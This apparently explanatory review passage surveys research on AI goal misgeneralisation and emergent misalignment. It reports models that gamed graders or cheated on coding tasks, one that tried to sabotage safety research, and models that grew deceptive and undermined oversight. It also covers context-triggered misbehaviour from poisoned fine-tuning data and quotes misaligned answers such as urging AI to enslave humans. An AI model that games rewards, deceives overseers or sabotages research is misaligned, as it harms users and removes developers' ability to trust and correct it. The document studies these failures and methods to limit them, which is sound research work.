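A model that writes good code may be trying to serve its user or to score well with the program that grades it. Both goals produce the same code as long as the grader rewards what the user wants, just as the coin is always at the end of the level in training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) separates the two goals by further training a model to believe that the grader rewards one thing and the user wants another. A reward-seeking model should then change its behaviour to match what it believes the grader rewards. The researchers suggest that the same approach could measure other tendencies that are hard to test because models can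 tell when they are being evaluated.

### Does the word "goal" add anything?

One could describe the CoinRun agent as running to the right, without attributing a goal to it. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. On their view, a measurement shows only how well a chosen model fits a system. A mouse walking towards cheese may want that piece, any cheese or relief from hunger, and its path is the same in each case.

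They also looked for goals inside networks. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. That is a reason to doubt this method, but others might succeed.

Describing an agent by its goal is useful if the description predicts behaviour that nobody has yet observed. "Move right" and "reach the wall" both fit the CoinRun agent's training, but they predict different behaviour if the agent can pass through the wall. Langosco and colleagues built such a wall, and the agent carried on through it all 114 times it got there. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall. That part and the part that chooses actions had learned different targets, so it is misleading to say the network has a single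 goal.

Brown and Young's evidence is broader. They put each agent in mazes with every possible pair of 24 objects, 276 pairs in all, and counted which object it reached first. They then gave each object a score, so that the chance of choosing *A* over *B* depended only on the difference:

$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

Scores fitted to three quarters of the data predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, whereas guessing would be right about half the time. An agent with no consistent preferences would not be so predictable.

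Another reply comes from interpretability research, which examines what happens inside a network. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied one of Langosco and colleagues' maze networks, trained with the cheese always near the top-right corner. The researchers found 11 groups of internal values that tracked the cheese's position. By changing one of 32,768 values, they could often steer the agent towards a place they had chosen, though not to every part of the maze. This is evidence that the network represents a target and uses it to choose its moves.

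The evidence is weaker for language models. Arghal and colleagues decoded a map of the grid from GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity, which showed the rough position of the goal square. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on this map, so many of the model's errors may have come from a poor map rather than a different goal. But changing that activity at a single layer did not alter the model's moves, so they could not establish that the model used the map.

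Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state their assumptions. One assumption to avoid is that an agent has a single fixed goal. Mini and colleagues' network reached the cheese in about 71% of roughly 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the old corner. Three distances in the maze predicted with 82% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese. Someone who tested it only in mazes with the cheese close by could easily have concluded that it had learned the right goal.

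## Language models changed broadly by training on one narrow task

Further training can make a language model go wrong on questions it used to answer well, whereas the CoinRun agent went wrong only when the coin moved. In February 2025 Jan Betley of Truthful AI, a non-profit research group, and colleagues reported that they had fine-tuned GPT-4o, the OpenAI model then behind most versions of ChatGPT, to write insecure computer code. The model also began giving hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming. Betley's team called the effect *emergent misalignment*. A misaligned model is one that acts against the interests of the people it should serve. *Nature* published the work in January 2026.

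### Insecure code and its controls

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes the training set of 6,000 examples. Each paired an ordinary request, such as one for a function that copies a file, with code that had a security flaw. Nothing in the data mentioned the flaws. According to Nature Asia's *Misaligned LLMs may spread bad behaviour across tasks* (2026), the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, so the training achieved its narrow aim.

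When the researchers asked for three philosophical thoughts, the model answered that AI should enslave humans. When they posed as someone fed up with their husband, it suggested muffins laced with antifreeze. However, it still refused to give them a recipe for napalm.

On eight questions that the researchers had selected, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. On a wider set of 48 questions, which they had fixed in advance, the rate was 5.9%. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, and *ContextLift* (2026) later tried the same data on two smaller open models. The studies used different graders, so small differences between the rates mean little:

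| Model trained on insecure code | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% on the eight selected questions, 5.9% on the wider set |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Some, at a lower rate than GPT-4o |
| GPT-4o mini | None, unless the question asked for code |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Some |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.8–5.2% on the eight selected questions |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No clear effect |

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control datasets on which Betley and colleagues also trained models. One contained secure code in reply to the same requests. The other contained the same insecure code, but the users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither dataset produced broad misalignment, so the insecure code alone was not enough to cause it. The effect seemed to depend on the assistant giving insecure code to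 someone who had not asked for it.

The researchers also compared the code-trained models with "jailbroken" models, which they had fine-tuned to stop refusing dangerous requests. The jailbroken models gave malicious answers to innocent questions much less often, so learning to comply with dangerous requests doesn't explain the code-trained models' behaviour either.

Later experiments found that training on the teaching version, meant as a control, can also produce misaligned models. In Nadaf's experiments with Qwen2.5-14B, models trained on the teaching version gave misaligned answers 4.5–8.0% of the time, slightly more than those trained on the original version. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the teaching version and found almost no misalignment on ordinary questions. When they placed the same questions inside a note about preparing materials for a class, the rate rose to 7.1%.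 The rate for models trained on secure code stayed near zero with or without the note.

Most of the earlier failures occurred when a system received inputs that its training had not prepared it for. The fine-tuned GPT-4o's misaligned answers, by contrast, were fluent and relevant. Training on the coding task had also changed how the model responded in conversations about boredom, money and marriage. The no-action baseline is easy to identify here because it is the same model without the fine-tuning.

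### Wrong advice has a stronger effect

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced and extended the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. Only the wrong answers produced misalignment, and they did so in every field. On 44 test questions, with a stricter grader than Betley's, the model trained on insecure code scored 17.7% for misalignment and the one trained on subtly wrong health advice scored 61.5%.

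They also produced the effect with reinforcement learning. A grading program rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for wrong answers in a single field, and the model became misaligned on other questions. Datasets of bad answers are usually written by another model told to answer badly, and might carry hidden traces of those instructions. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because the reward is only a number.

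### Why a general change may be easier to learn

Owain Evans, who directs Truthful AI, set out the leading explanation in a mid-2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. A chatbot plays a character, the helpful assistant. Fine-tuning on insecure code has to change that character into one who would write such code. The new character could be someone who sabotages software but is otherwise kind and honest, or someone who is malicious in general. The model's original training text contains few people who are malicious only about software, so fine-tuning more easily produces the generally malicious character.

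Evans put this in terms of prior probabilities, which Bayes' rule makes precise. Let *D* be the training data, *G* a character who is malicious everywhere and *N* one who is malicious only when writing code:

$$\frac{P(G\mid D)}{P(N\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid G)}{P(D\mid N)}\times\frac{P(G)}{P(N)}$$

Both characters would write the insecure code, so the first fraction on the right is about 1. More examples of the same kind don't change that fraction, so the result depends on which character was more plausible to begin with. In the control where the code was requested for teaching, a helpful assistant would also have supplied it, so there was little reason for the character to change.

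This is a way of thinking about training and doesn't describe what a network computes. Evans said there is no full explanation yet, because networks can also learn very specific behaviours. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), Soligo and colleagues (2026) argue from experiments that broad misalignment is easier to induce than task-specific misalignment.

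Nadaf tested the related prediction that a fixed number of bad examples has more effect when they come from several fields. This would follow if bad examples work as evidence about a character, because incompetence or malice across medicine, finance and sport is hard to explain as a local quirk. If broad misalignment were only a by-product of heavy training in one field, spreading the examples out should weaken it. Spreading them over four fields increased broad misalignment by more than the added variety alone could explain.

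Nadaf's other test, which looked at the first step of training, gave weaker support. In 69% of 75 groups of test questions, a first step on insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers more strongly than a first step on the teaching version did. But the difference was only about 7% of the push the two had in common, and a first step on harmless chat pushed more strongly than either.

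### A bad character inside the network

If training amplifies a character that the model already represents, researchers should be able to find that character in the model's internal activity. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity down into features, each corresponding to a direction in the space of possible activity. They compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad data and picked the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most. They then added each one to the original model and subtracted it from the misaligned models to see which features controlled the behaviour.

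The most effective feature was called the "toxic persona" because, in ordinary text, it was active mainly on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o raised the misalignment score from 0% to 57%, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its activity alone was enough to separate every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. References to a "bad boy persona" also appeared in the written reasoning of some of the reasoning models before a harmful answer.

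A follow-up, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined features that had become less active. The researchers link the feature with the largest drop to the assistant's normal character, and restoring its activity brought misalignment below 1%.

The toxic persona can't fully explain how the models changed. Adding it made GPT-4o recommend illegal acts but never made it state wrong facts, whereas the models trained on wrong advice got facts wrong on 61–92% of the relevant tests.

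Nadaf tested whether the character exists in the model before any harmful training. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B the same answers twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, the difference in the model's internal activity reflected the described speaker. Removing this difference from the model's activity throughout harmful fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random part of the same size changed nothing. Adding the difference to the model without fine-tuning made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

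In this experiment, the addition is more convincing than the removal. The removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, which may be the only reason it prevented misalignment.

Another explanation doesn't require the model to take on a bad character. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that narrow fine-tuning erodes the alignment that earlier training built up. The weakened assistant feature is consistent with this. But Wang and colleagues got about as much misalignment by fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, which is hard to explain if the cause is damage to safety training.

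Li and colleagues argue that the effect is ordinary generalisation, strongest near the training data and weaker further away, rather than the result of a single internal direction or an evil character. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how similar 822 prompts were to the fine-tuning data. The more similar a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the correlation between a prompt's distance from the fine-tuning data and the harmfulness of the answer averaged −0.73.

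The correlation probably makes individual answers look more predictable than they are, because Li and colleagues averaged the prompts in groups and reported the network layer that gave the best result. They also argue that a model instructed to be evil shows no such pattern. This is true of the average across four models, but in Olmo 3.1, one of the four, the instruction produced a correlation of −0.66, almost the same as fine-tuning did.

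Their evidence against a single direction is stronger. The directions from models trained on medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical, but the medical and insecure-code directions had a similarity of about zero. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medically trained Olmo raised misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%, whereas removing the model's own direction cut it to 1.3%. A developer therefore can't count on removing one direction to reduce misalignment from every kind of bad data.

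A bad character could still be part of the explanation if some prompts bring it out more than others. The seafood experiment shows how much this can depend on the prompt.

### Misbehaviour that appears only near the sea

Dubiński and colleagues, a team that includes Evans, fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. Every fish or seafood recipe contained a poisonous ingredient, without any warning, and every other recipe was normal. When a fifth of the recipes were poisonous, the model gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions. It also did as well as the original GPT-4o on a standard test of truthfulness. Small changes to the questions brought out the problem:

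| Topic of the question | Ordinary version | Sea version |
|---|---|---|
| Making a quick buck (in the maritime industry) | 0% | 4.3% |
| Historical guests for a (seafood) dinner party | 0% | 1.4% |
| Being bored on a road trip (fishing trip) | 0% | 8.7% |

Evans gave an example of what such an answer looks like: steal cargo from ships. Nothing in the recipes concerned theft.

The comparison of characters helps to explain this result. Someone who is malicious everywhere would have poisoned the beef as well, so the normal recipes are evidence against that character, but not against one who is malicious only when the topic is the sea. In CoinRun, a few levels with a moved coin corrected most of the agent's behaviour because they directly contradicted the wrong goal, whereas the normal recipes contradicted bad behaviour only for dishes without fish.

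*ContextLift* repeated the experiment on the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B and found a less clear-cut result. The model gave misaligned answers 5.4% of the time without any cue and 17.8% of the time with a marine cue. A sentence that set the scene in a kitchen raised the rate to 25.3%, so the model had learned to react partly to cooking in general.

Insecure code also has a conditional form. Dubiński and colleagues mixed it with helpful answers to everyday questions and tested the models twice, once normally and once with an instruction to give each answer as a piece of text in the programming language Python:

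| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, normal | GPT-4o, Python format | GPT-4.1, normal | GPT-4.1, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4% | **22.3%** | under 2.1% | **31.2%** |
| 90% | under 0.4% | **25.0%** | under 2.1% | **43.3%** |

Some misalignment appeared in the Python format even when only 5% of the data was insecure code.

An ordinary safety test can easily miss such a fault because it samples general questions, few of which contain the cue. Suppose ten of a test's 1,000 questions touch on the sea, and the model misbehaves on 5% of those ten. The expected number of bad answers is 0.5, and the model has about a 60% chance of a perfect score. Testing it on recipes held out of training would reveal the poison, but not the advice about stealing cargo. To find that advice, a tester would need to suspect beforehand that mentions of the sea trigger it, and developers who don't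 know that their data contain a bad subset have no reason to. Users could still trigger it by mentioning something as common as a fishing trip.

### How much correct data undoes the damage

On ordinary questions, very little correct data is needed to reverse the change. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the GPT-4o model that had scored 17.7% after training on insecure code. About 120 examples of secure code lowered its score to 0.1%. The same amount of correct health advice, used instead, lowered it to 0.5%, even though health is unrelated to code. Some of the other bad behaviours they measured had not fully returned to normal after five times as much training.

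The repair was less complete with the Python instruction. Dubiński and colleagues gave a code-trained GPT-4o 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. It then looked aligned on ordinary questions, but 0.41% of its answers in the Python format were misaligned, about ten times the rate on ordinary questions. The original GPT-4o had none. That rate is low, but Evans pointed out that with a billion users a month, even a 1-in-1,000 chance of bad behaviour would affect many people.

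Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, question how quick the repair is. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice and then on safe advice, and 40 safe examples seemed to be enough. The model stayed aligned when they trained it on the risky advice again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and a second round of risky advice could misalign the model again. This doesn't refute the OpenAI result, which came from a different model and different data, but anyone repeating that experiment should match the lengths of the answers.

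### Realistic training and newer models

Developers rarely fine-tune a model on only bad answers. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect data, their ordinary test detected misalignment once about 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic-persona feature became more active when only 5% of the data was bad, so it might serve as an early warning of misalignment.

Broad changes can also arise more naturally, when a model learns to cheat. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Evans described an Anthropic experiment in which a model could get a high score on some coding tasks without doing all the work. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to behave badly in ways unrelated to coding. When Anthropic set it to work on real safety-research code, it tried to sabotage the research. Dubiński and colleagues add that after further training for good behaviour in conversation,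 the model remained misaligned only in some contexts.

OpenAI's version of the experiment had a narrower effect. Models that learned to cheat on real coding problems scored 0% on the main misalignment test but became more deceptive and more likely to undermine oversight. Wang and colleagues also found an unplanned case in an internal version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained to answer every request for use in its own evaluations. This model sometimes recommended suicide to vulnerable users without being asked. The researchers think it probably generalised this from its training to comply.

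Li and colleagues found the effect in the newer open models Qwen3.5-27B, Gemma 3 and Olmo 3.1. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause it. They found that models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in quite different ways, for example in how often they deceived or discriminated.

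Wang and colleagues found that misalignment generally increased with size among versions of GPT-4o large enough to answer coherently. Evans was more cautious, saying that the link between misalignment and a model's strength is poorly understood, but that bigger models do not escape the problem. None of these studies fine-tuned the strongest closed models of late 2026.

### Doubts about the measurements

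The headline rate of 20% comes from eight questions the researchers selected, and it falls by more than two thirds on the wider set. The wording of the training data also affects how much misalignment results. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing its content, the code versions caused about half as much misalignment. A figure such as 20% is therefore specific to one model, one dataset and one set of questions.

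Another model usually grades each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer typically counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Nadaf found that one such grader used only about ten different marks, so the measured rate of misalignment depended heavily on how often it gave one particular mark. Li and colleagues compared their grader with human ratings of 200 answers and found a correlation of 0.60, which they regard as reliable and which is about the same as the agreement between different grading models. That is adequate for comparing large groups of answers, but the mark for any single answer could easily be wrong.

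Graders can also count answers that don't show misalignment spreading. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports that many answers marked as misaligned didn't seem to belong in that category. A model that gives risky financial advice after being trained on it has only learned its task. The 61.5% for health advice is open to this objection, because nearly 23% of the test questions were about health. But even if the model gave misaligned answers to all of those, it must also have given them to about half of the other questions.

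Domingues and colleagues designed their study to meet these objections. They used 3,202 test items, scored eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, excluded items from the same field as the training data, and graded the answers with two unrelated models. For 12 of the 13 datasets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers, and these controls showed almost no misalignment. The choice of questions and grader can change the size of the effect considerably, but it would also have affected the controls, so it can't account for the difference between them and the other models.

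## Methods that limit the damage and how well they work

The obvious remedy for a narrow system is to train it on a wider range of examples. A small amount of correct data repaired most of the harm in the fine-tuned language models, and moving the coin in a few training levels did much the same for the CoinRun agent. Developers can also have the system pass unfamiliar cases to a person, stop it from optimising too hard, or penalise it for changing things outside its task. All of these methods require some knowledge of what the system might get wrong, which developers often lack.

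### Broader training and the error that unlabelled data cannot reveal

Suppose a developer has labelled data from an old setting but only unlabelled data from a new one. Ben-David and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, proved a limit on how much worse a model can do there. Their result covers models that sort cases into two classes. Let *R_P(f)* and *R_Q(f)* be the share of cases that model *f* gets wrong in the old and new settings. Then

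$$R_Q(f)\;\le\;R_P(f)+D+\lambda$$

*D* is a distance between the settings. For any two models the developer might have chosen, compare how often they disagree in the old setting and in the new one; *D* is the largest difference for any pair. The last term, *λ*, is the smallest total error that any single model could have over the two settings:

$$\lambda=\min_{g}\,\bigl[R_P(g)+R_Q(g)\bigr]$$

The proof takes three steps, with *g* as the model that achieves this minimum.

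1. If *f* is wrong about a case in the new setting, then either *g* is wrong too or the two disagree. So *R_Q(f)* is at most *R_Q(g)* plus the rate at which they disagree there.
2. By the definition of *D*, they disagree in the new setting at most *D* more often than in the old one.
3. When they disagree in the old setting, one of them is wrong, so they disagree there at most *R_P(f)* + *R_P(g)* of the time.

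Adding these up gives the bound. If a model is wrong 5% of the time in the old setting, *D* is 10 points and *λ* is 4 points, it is wrong at most 19% of the time in the new setting.

Estimating *λ* requires labels from the new setting, but estimating *D* does not, because checking whether two models disagree doesn't require knowing which is right. In an invented example, half the leaves in each of two fields are sick. Sick leaves are pale in the old field and dark in the new one, which grows a different variety. The soil is red in one field and grey in the other, so a model that uses soil colour can apply the right rule in each, and *λ* is zero. If a developer removes the soil colour to make the fields look alike, *D* falls to zero, but *λ* rises to 1, because any rule that is right in one field is now wrong in the other. A model that is perfect in the old field will therefore get every leaf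 in the new one wrong.

Adversarial alignment runs this risk because it hides which field a picture came from. This may be why it lowered the cotton weed detector's score on soybean. The 25 labelled pictures that helped the same detector so much contained the information about *λ* that unlabelled pictures lack.

Other methods learn from several settings at once. Some look for features whose link to the answer is the same in every setting, and others give extra weight to the setting where the model does worst. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) compared such methods with ordinary training on seven image datasets, tuning all of them carefully. None beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) tested methods on shifts from real use, including wheat photographed in different countries, and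 found none that consistently beat ordinary training.

The gap was still there in 2026. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained three networks to classify aerial scenes from one collection of images, then tested them on matching classes from two others, called AID and UCMerced:

| Network | Accuracy, familiar images → AID | Accuracy, familiar images → UCMerced |
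|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 97.5% → 88.2% | 98.2% → **84.4%** |
| ResNet-50 | 97.7% → 91.0% | 98.4% → 88.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 97.9% → 93.3% | 98.8% → **91.5%** |

The three networks were almost equal on familiar images, but ViT-B/16 lost only about half as many points as ResNet-18 on unfamiliar ones. The networks differ in both size and design, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the gap. Larger, more specialised models don't fully solve the problem either. In a 2026 benchmark by Doerksen and Kerner, cited by Almansour and Tonguz, even models built for aerial and satellite images performed inconsistently across different kinds of shift.

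### When varied training favours the wrong strategy

Varied training can also strengthen an unwanted strategy. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks. One such strategy is reward-seeking, which means doing whatever the grader rewards.

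A simplified calculation, not taken from the paper, shows how this could happen. Suppose each training episode in which a strategy succeeds makes it 1% more likely, and a trick that works on only one task starts out 1,000 times as likely as reward-seeking. If training consists of 1,000 episodes of that task, the likelihood of both strategies grows by the same factor and the trick keeps its lead. If the episodes are split evenly across ten tasks, the trick can succeed in only 100 of them and its likelihood grows 2.7-fold, while reward-seeking can succeed in all 1,000 and its likelihood grows about 21,000-fold. Reward-seeking ends up nearly eight times as likely as the trick.

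*Physics of RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a toy model to reach a similar hypothesis, which is that enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate no matter how unlikely it is at first.

This doesn't contradict the CoinRun result, because moving the coins made the two goals earn different rewards. Adding many more kinds of coding problem won't do that if the grader's scores match the user's judgment on all of them.

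Evidence from real models is limited. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run. They made each version believe that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, and the later versions sided more with the grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate this on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. The two models were trained differently, so both results may be right. Neither experiment isolates the effect of variety in training tasks, which would require training otherwise identical models on more and fewer kinds of task.

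The content of the varied examples also matters. In another experiment, a model was trained with reinforcement learning on realistic situations that called for truthfulness, fairness and caution. It did better on most of over 50 separate tests of good behaviour than a model given the same amount of other training.

### Noticing unfamiliar inputs and calling a person

If training can't cover every setting, software can compare new inputs with the training data and pass unfamiliar ones to a person. Almansour and Tonguz tested two ways of doing this with free software.

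One kind of detector runs a statistical test for whether a batch of images differs from the training images. Bigger batches generally made the shift to UCMerced easier to detect. The Cramér–von Mises test did consistently well with only 16 images, while a detector based on Hellinger distance rarely detected the shift without larger batches. The study scored these detectors by the share of shifted batches they flagged, so a detector that flagged every batch would get a perfect score. Statistical tests normally limit false alarms caused by random variation in unchanged data, but they don't limit alarms about real changes that do no harm, such as a crop growing taller.

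Batches also take time to fill. A weeding machine that takes two pictures a second and moves at two metres a second will cover 64 metres before it has a batch of 64 pictures.

The other kind of detector scores every image as it arrives, typically in under a millisecond, but is much less accurate. The six that Almansour and Tonguz tried had AUROCs of only 0.71 to 0.77. The most accurate was also the slowest, at 3.7 milliseconds per image.

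They also report a false-positive rate of 83% to 88% at a true-positive rate of 95%. The meaning of this depends on whether "positive" refers to unfamiliar or familiar images, but both readings are discouraging. Suppose a drone takes 1,000 images, of which 20 are unfamiliar, and the rate is 83%:

| Setting | Unfamiliar images flagged | Familiar images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Catch 95% of unfamiliar images | 19 of 20 | **813 of 980** |
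| Let 95% of familiar images through | **3 of 20** | 49 of 980 |

A person who spent a minute on each image flagged at the first setting would need almost 14 hours. ResNet-18 still classified 84% of the unfamiliar images correctly, so it would have misclassified only about three of the 19. The person would also find some errors among the familiar images, but could have found those by checking images at random.

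Handing a case to a person is worthwhile if the chance of an error, multiplied by the harm it would do, outweighs the effort of checking. That favours detectors for rare but serious mistakes and counts against them for minor ones. The check also helps only if the person does better than the machine. A tired nurse who has answered 25 false sepsis alerts may not, and a farm worker looking at the same blurred leaf may not either. Sometimes the safest response doesn't need a person. A hoe can lift its blades when the camera image looks strange, and the only harm is that a few weeds survive.

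No detector of this kind can flag a problem that doesn't show in the inputs. Dropout entropy rose on the badly timed crop maps because those images looked different, but a groundnut field can look just like a maize field to a program that isn't told the crop. The houses that Zillow overpaid for may also have looked normal in the data. A system with an incomplete objective does harm on familiar inputs, where there is no shift to detect.

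### Choosing from the best of a trusted set

Limiting optimisation is meant to reduce the damage from bad objectives. Jessica Taylor (2016) proposed the *quantiliser*, which Cross and colleagues recommend as an example of this approach. The quantiliser starts from a set of actions that people trust, such as the fertiliser plans that farmers in a district already use. It ranks them by the proxy, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks one of those at random.

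Let *p(a)* be the probability of action *a* in the trusted set and *h(a)* the harm it does, which is never below zero. An action in the top fraction becomes 1/*q* times as likely as before, and every other action becomes impossible. So

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantiliser}}[h]=\frac1q\sum_{a\,\in\,\text{top } q}p(a)\,h(a)\;\le\;\frac1q\sum_{\text{all }a}p(a)\,h(a)=\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{trusted}}[h]$$

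The expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times that of the trusted set, and nobody has to know which actions are harmful. In an invented example, farmers have used 10,000 plans equally often. One of them ruins the field and costs ten tonnes of crop per hectare, and the rest are harmless. A plan picked at random does an expected 0.001 tonnes of harm. With *q* = 0.01, the quantiliser picks from the 100 plans that score best, so its expected harm is at most 0.1 tonnes:

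| *q* | Plans it picks from | Highest possible chance of ruin | Highest possible expected harm, tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 |
| **0.01** | **100** | **1%** | **0.1** |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 100% | 10 |

The last row shows an ordinary optimiser, which always picks the plan with the highest proxy score, so ruin is certain if the ruinous plan scores highest.

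The guarantee depends on how safe the trusted actions are. Following the official guide for the simulated Florida field leached 213 kg of nitrate per hectare, so a quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 that started from that practice could leach up to 21,300 kg without breaking the bound. The ordinary profit-trained policy leached far less than the guide's practice. A quantiliser is useful where familiar actions are nearly harmless and rare, extreme ones are dangerous, but normal farming already causes substantial pollution. Moving to a new crop also undermines the method, since plans that are safe for maize may not be safe for groundnut.

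The bound also weakens when the quantiliser makes repeated choices. If harm occurs only when one particular action follows another, and the quantiliser picks each action separately, that pair can become 10,000 times as likely. Picking a whole season's plan at once brings the factor back to 100.

Language-model developers use a related method, in which a model writes *n* answers and a scoring model picks the best. Any given answer becomes at most *n* times as likely, so picking the best of 100 has the same bound as *q* = 0.01. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) tested this method in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a scoring model with 6 billion parameters to stand in for people's real preferences, and trained smaller models to imitate it as proxies. When they picked answers by a proxy, the true score followed

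$$\text{true score}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\ln n-\tfrac{n-1}{n}}$$

where *α* and *β* depend on the proxy. The score rises at first, peaks when *d* is *α*/2*β*, and then falls. Because *d* grows slowly, from about 1.2 for ten answers to 2.4 for a thousand, picking from a few more answers does little damage. But the researchers could find the peak only because they had the model that defined the true score. With real users, nobody has one.

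### Stopping early and revising the objective

Early stopping has the same difficulty, because the harvest in the yield-and-soil example kept rising after true value had begun to fall. For reinforcement learning, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) proposed a rule that stops training while every true objective within a chosen distance of the proxy would still be improving. The rule gives up some possible gains, and someone still has to know how far the proxy might be from the true objective.

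Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose changing the proxy repeatedly instead. Their method depends on the *sensitivity* of each attribute, which is how much true value *U* increases per unit of resources spent on it. With *C* for cost and *s_i* for the level of attribute *i*:

$$\text{sensitivity}_i=\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}$$

At regular intervals, a person gives the system a new proxy made of the most sensitive attributes. In the farm example, *U* is yield plus soil condition, and the cost of having yield *x* and soil *y* is 2ˣ + 2ʸ. Suppose a yield-maximising program has already pushed the farm to a yield of 4 and a soil condition of 2:

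| Yield | Soil | Sensitivity of yield | Sensitivity of soil | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.09 | **0.36** | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 0.12 | **0.18** | 6.58 |
| 3.32 | 3.32 | 0.14 | 0.14 | **6.64** |

True value is now four times as sensitive to soil as to yield, so the person should tell the program to improve the soil. That remains the right instruction until the two sensitivities are equal, which is where true value is highest. If nobody checks in time, the program will keep improving the soil until the yield is zero.

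Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that each revision improves the outcome if the system changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up and never reduces one attribute without increasing another. Without the second condition, the system might destroy a great deal of soil for a tiny gain in yield, and the only plan that is safe in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. A stricter version keeps every attribute outside the current proxy unchanged and trades the most sensitive attribute against the least sensitive. Under further assumptions about the shapes of *U* and *C*, this version eventually reaches the best possible state.

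Neth objects that people use a proxy to avoid measuring certain things, but the scheme assumes they can measure those things. Every attribute must be measurable, because any of them may have to enter the proxy at some point. People also need to know true value to calculate the sensitivities. The stricter version also requires them to hold some attributes constant, even though nobody may be able to observe those attributes.

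Neth prefers a more modest approach called "chill optimization". People run the best proxy they have, stop when things seem to be getting worse, and then look for a better proxy. They only need to know whether true value is rising or falling. The method may not find the best state, and it may not even improve on the starting one, since value can fall from the first step.

Neth acknowledges that even the direction of change can be hard to judge. Harm may appear late, as it did in Zillow's sales figures. It may also have another cause, so a farmer whose soil declines during a drought can't easily tell whether the program is to blame. The system also has to let people switch it off, which is no problem with a fertiliser recommender but may be with a more capable agent.

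Using several proxies at once gives some protection, because one may detect damage that another misses, but it doesn't protect an attribute that none of them measures.

### Penalising side effects

A designer who can't list everything worth protecting could tell the system to change as little as possible outside its task. Ideally, every attribute omitted from the proxy would stay where it was. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, any gain in the proxy would then be an equal gain in true value, provided the proxy weighs the other attributes correctly. A farm that starts with yield and soil both at 3 could raise its yield to 3.58 and would then have to stop. But the system would have to protect attributes that nobody has named.

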